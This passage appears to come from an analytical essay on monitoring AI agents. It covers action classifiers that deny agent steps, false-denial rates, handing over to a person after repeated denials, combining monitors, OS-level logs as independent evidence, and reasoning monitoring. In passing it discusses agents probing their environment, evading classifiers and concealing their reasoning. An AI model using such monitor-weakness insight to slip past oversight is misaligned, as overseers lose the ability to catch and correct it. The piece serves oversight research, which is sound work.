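Letting an agent try something else after a denial is practical because a false denial then usually means only one retry. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent that takes 500 reviewed actions will face two false denials on average. If each false denial ended the session, and the errors were independent, about 87% of such sessions would end early.

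Anthropic also limits the feedback by stopping the agent and handing over to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. That limit seems reasonable for overeager agents, which should benefit from an explanation of what they did wrong. The same explanation would help an agent that was trying to evade the classifier, and the published results don't measure how much. Aonzo and colleagues recommend treating an agent's repeated probing of its environment as a warning sign in itself. A record of denied actions could reveal such probing if somebody reviewed it across sessions as well as within them.

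### Does independent evidence beat a better model?

In the plant studies, a second source of data often helped more than a more complex model. Feng and colleagues found something similar for AI monitors, where a small monitor combined with their detector of unusual conversations did at least as well as a monitor 20 times larger without the detector. Combining five monitors of the same design didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

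But the detector of unusual conversations read the same text as the monitor, so it didn't provide independent evidence. It used the same data differently, much like the grid test that compared each estimate with the grid's usual states. Larger monitors also caught more misbehaviour than smaller ones, so improving the model still has some value.

One experiment gives some reason to combine different models. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), text altered to look safe to one classifier raised another classifier's average danger score from 0.05 to 0.78. The experiment used only 22 examples, none of them designed to fool both classifiers at once.

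AgentSpy's record is closer to independent evidence because the operating system produces it, regardless of what the agent writes. Bühler and colleagues found that it caused no significant slowdown, although their test could detect only large slowdowns. A company could compare this record with the agent's own account, just as a plant could compare readings taken beside the sensors with those that reach the SCADA server.

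Giving a monitor more to read can make it worse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when shown less. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and tool-call results to a classifier's input, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and results produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages are useful because they come from someone other than the agent and establish what the agent had permission to do.

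Anthropic regards its action classifier and the monitoring of written reasoning as complementary. The classifier may still block an action by an agent that conceals its reasoning, and an agent whose actions look harmless may reveal its aims in its reasoning. Companies can measure how much each method adds, and Davies and Bearman recommend that they publish their monitors' results with actions alone, with reasoning alone and with the full record. If reasoning added little, a company would have good reason to focus on other sources of evidence.
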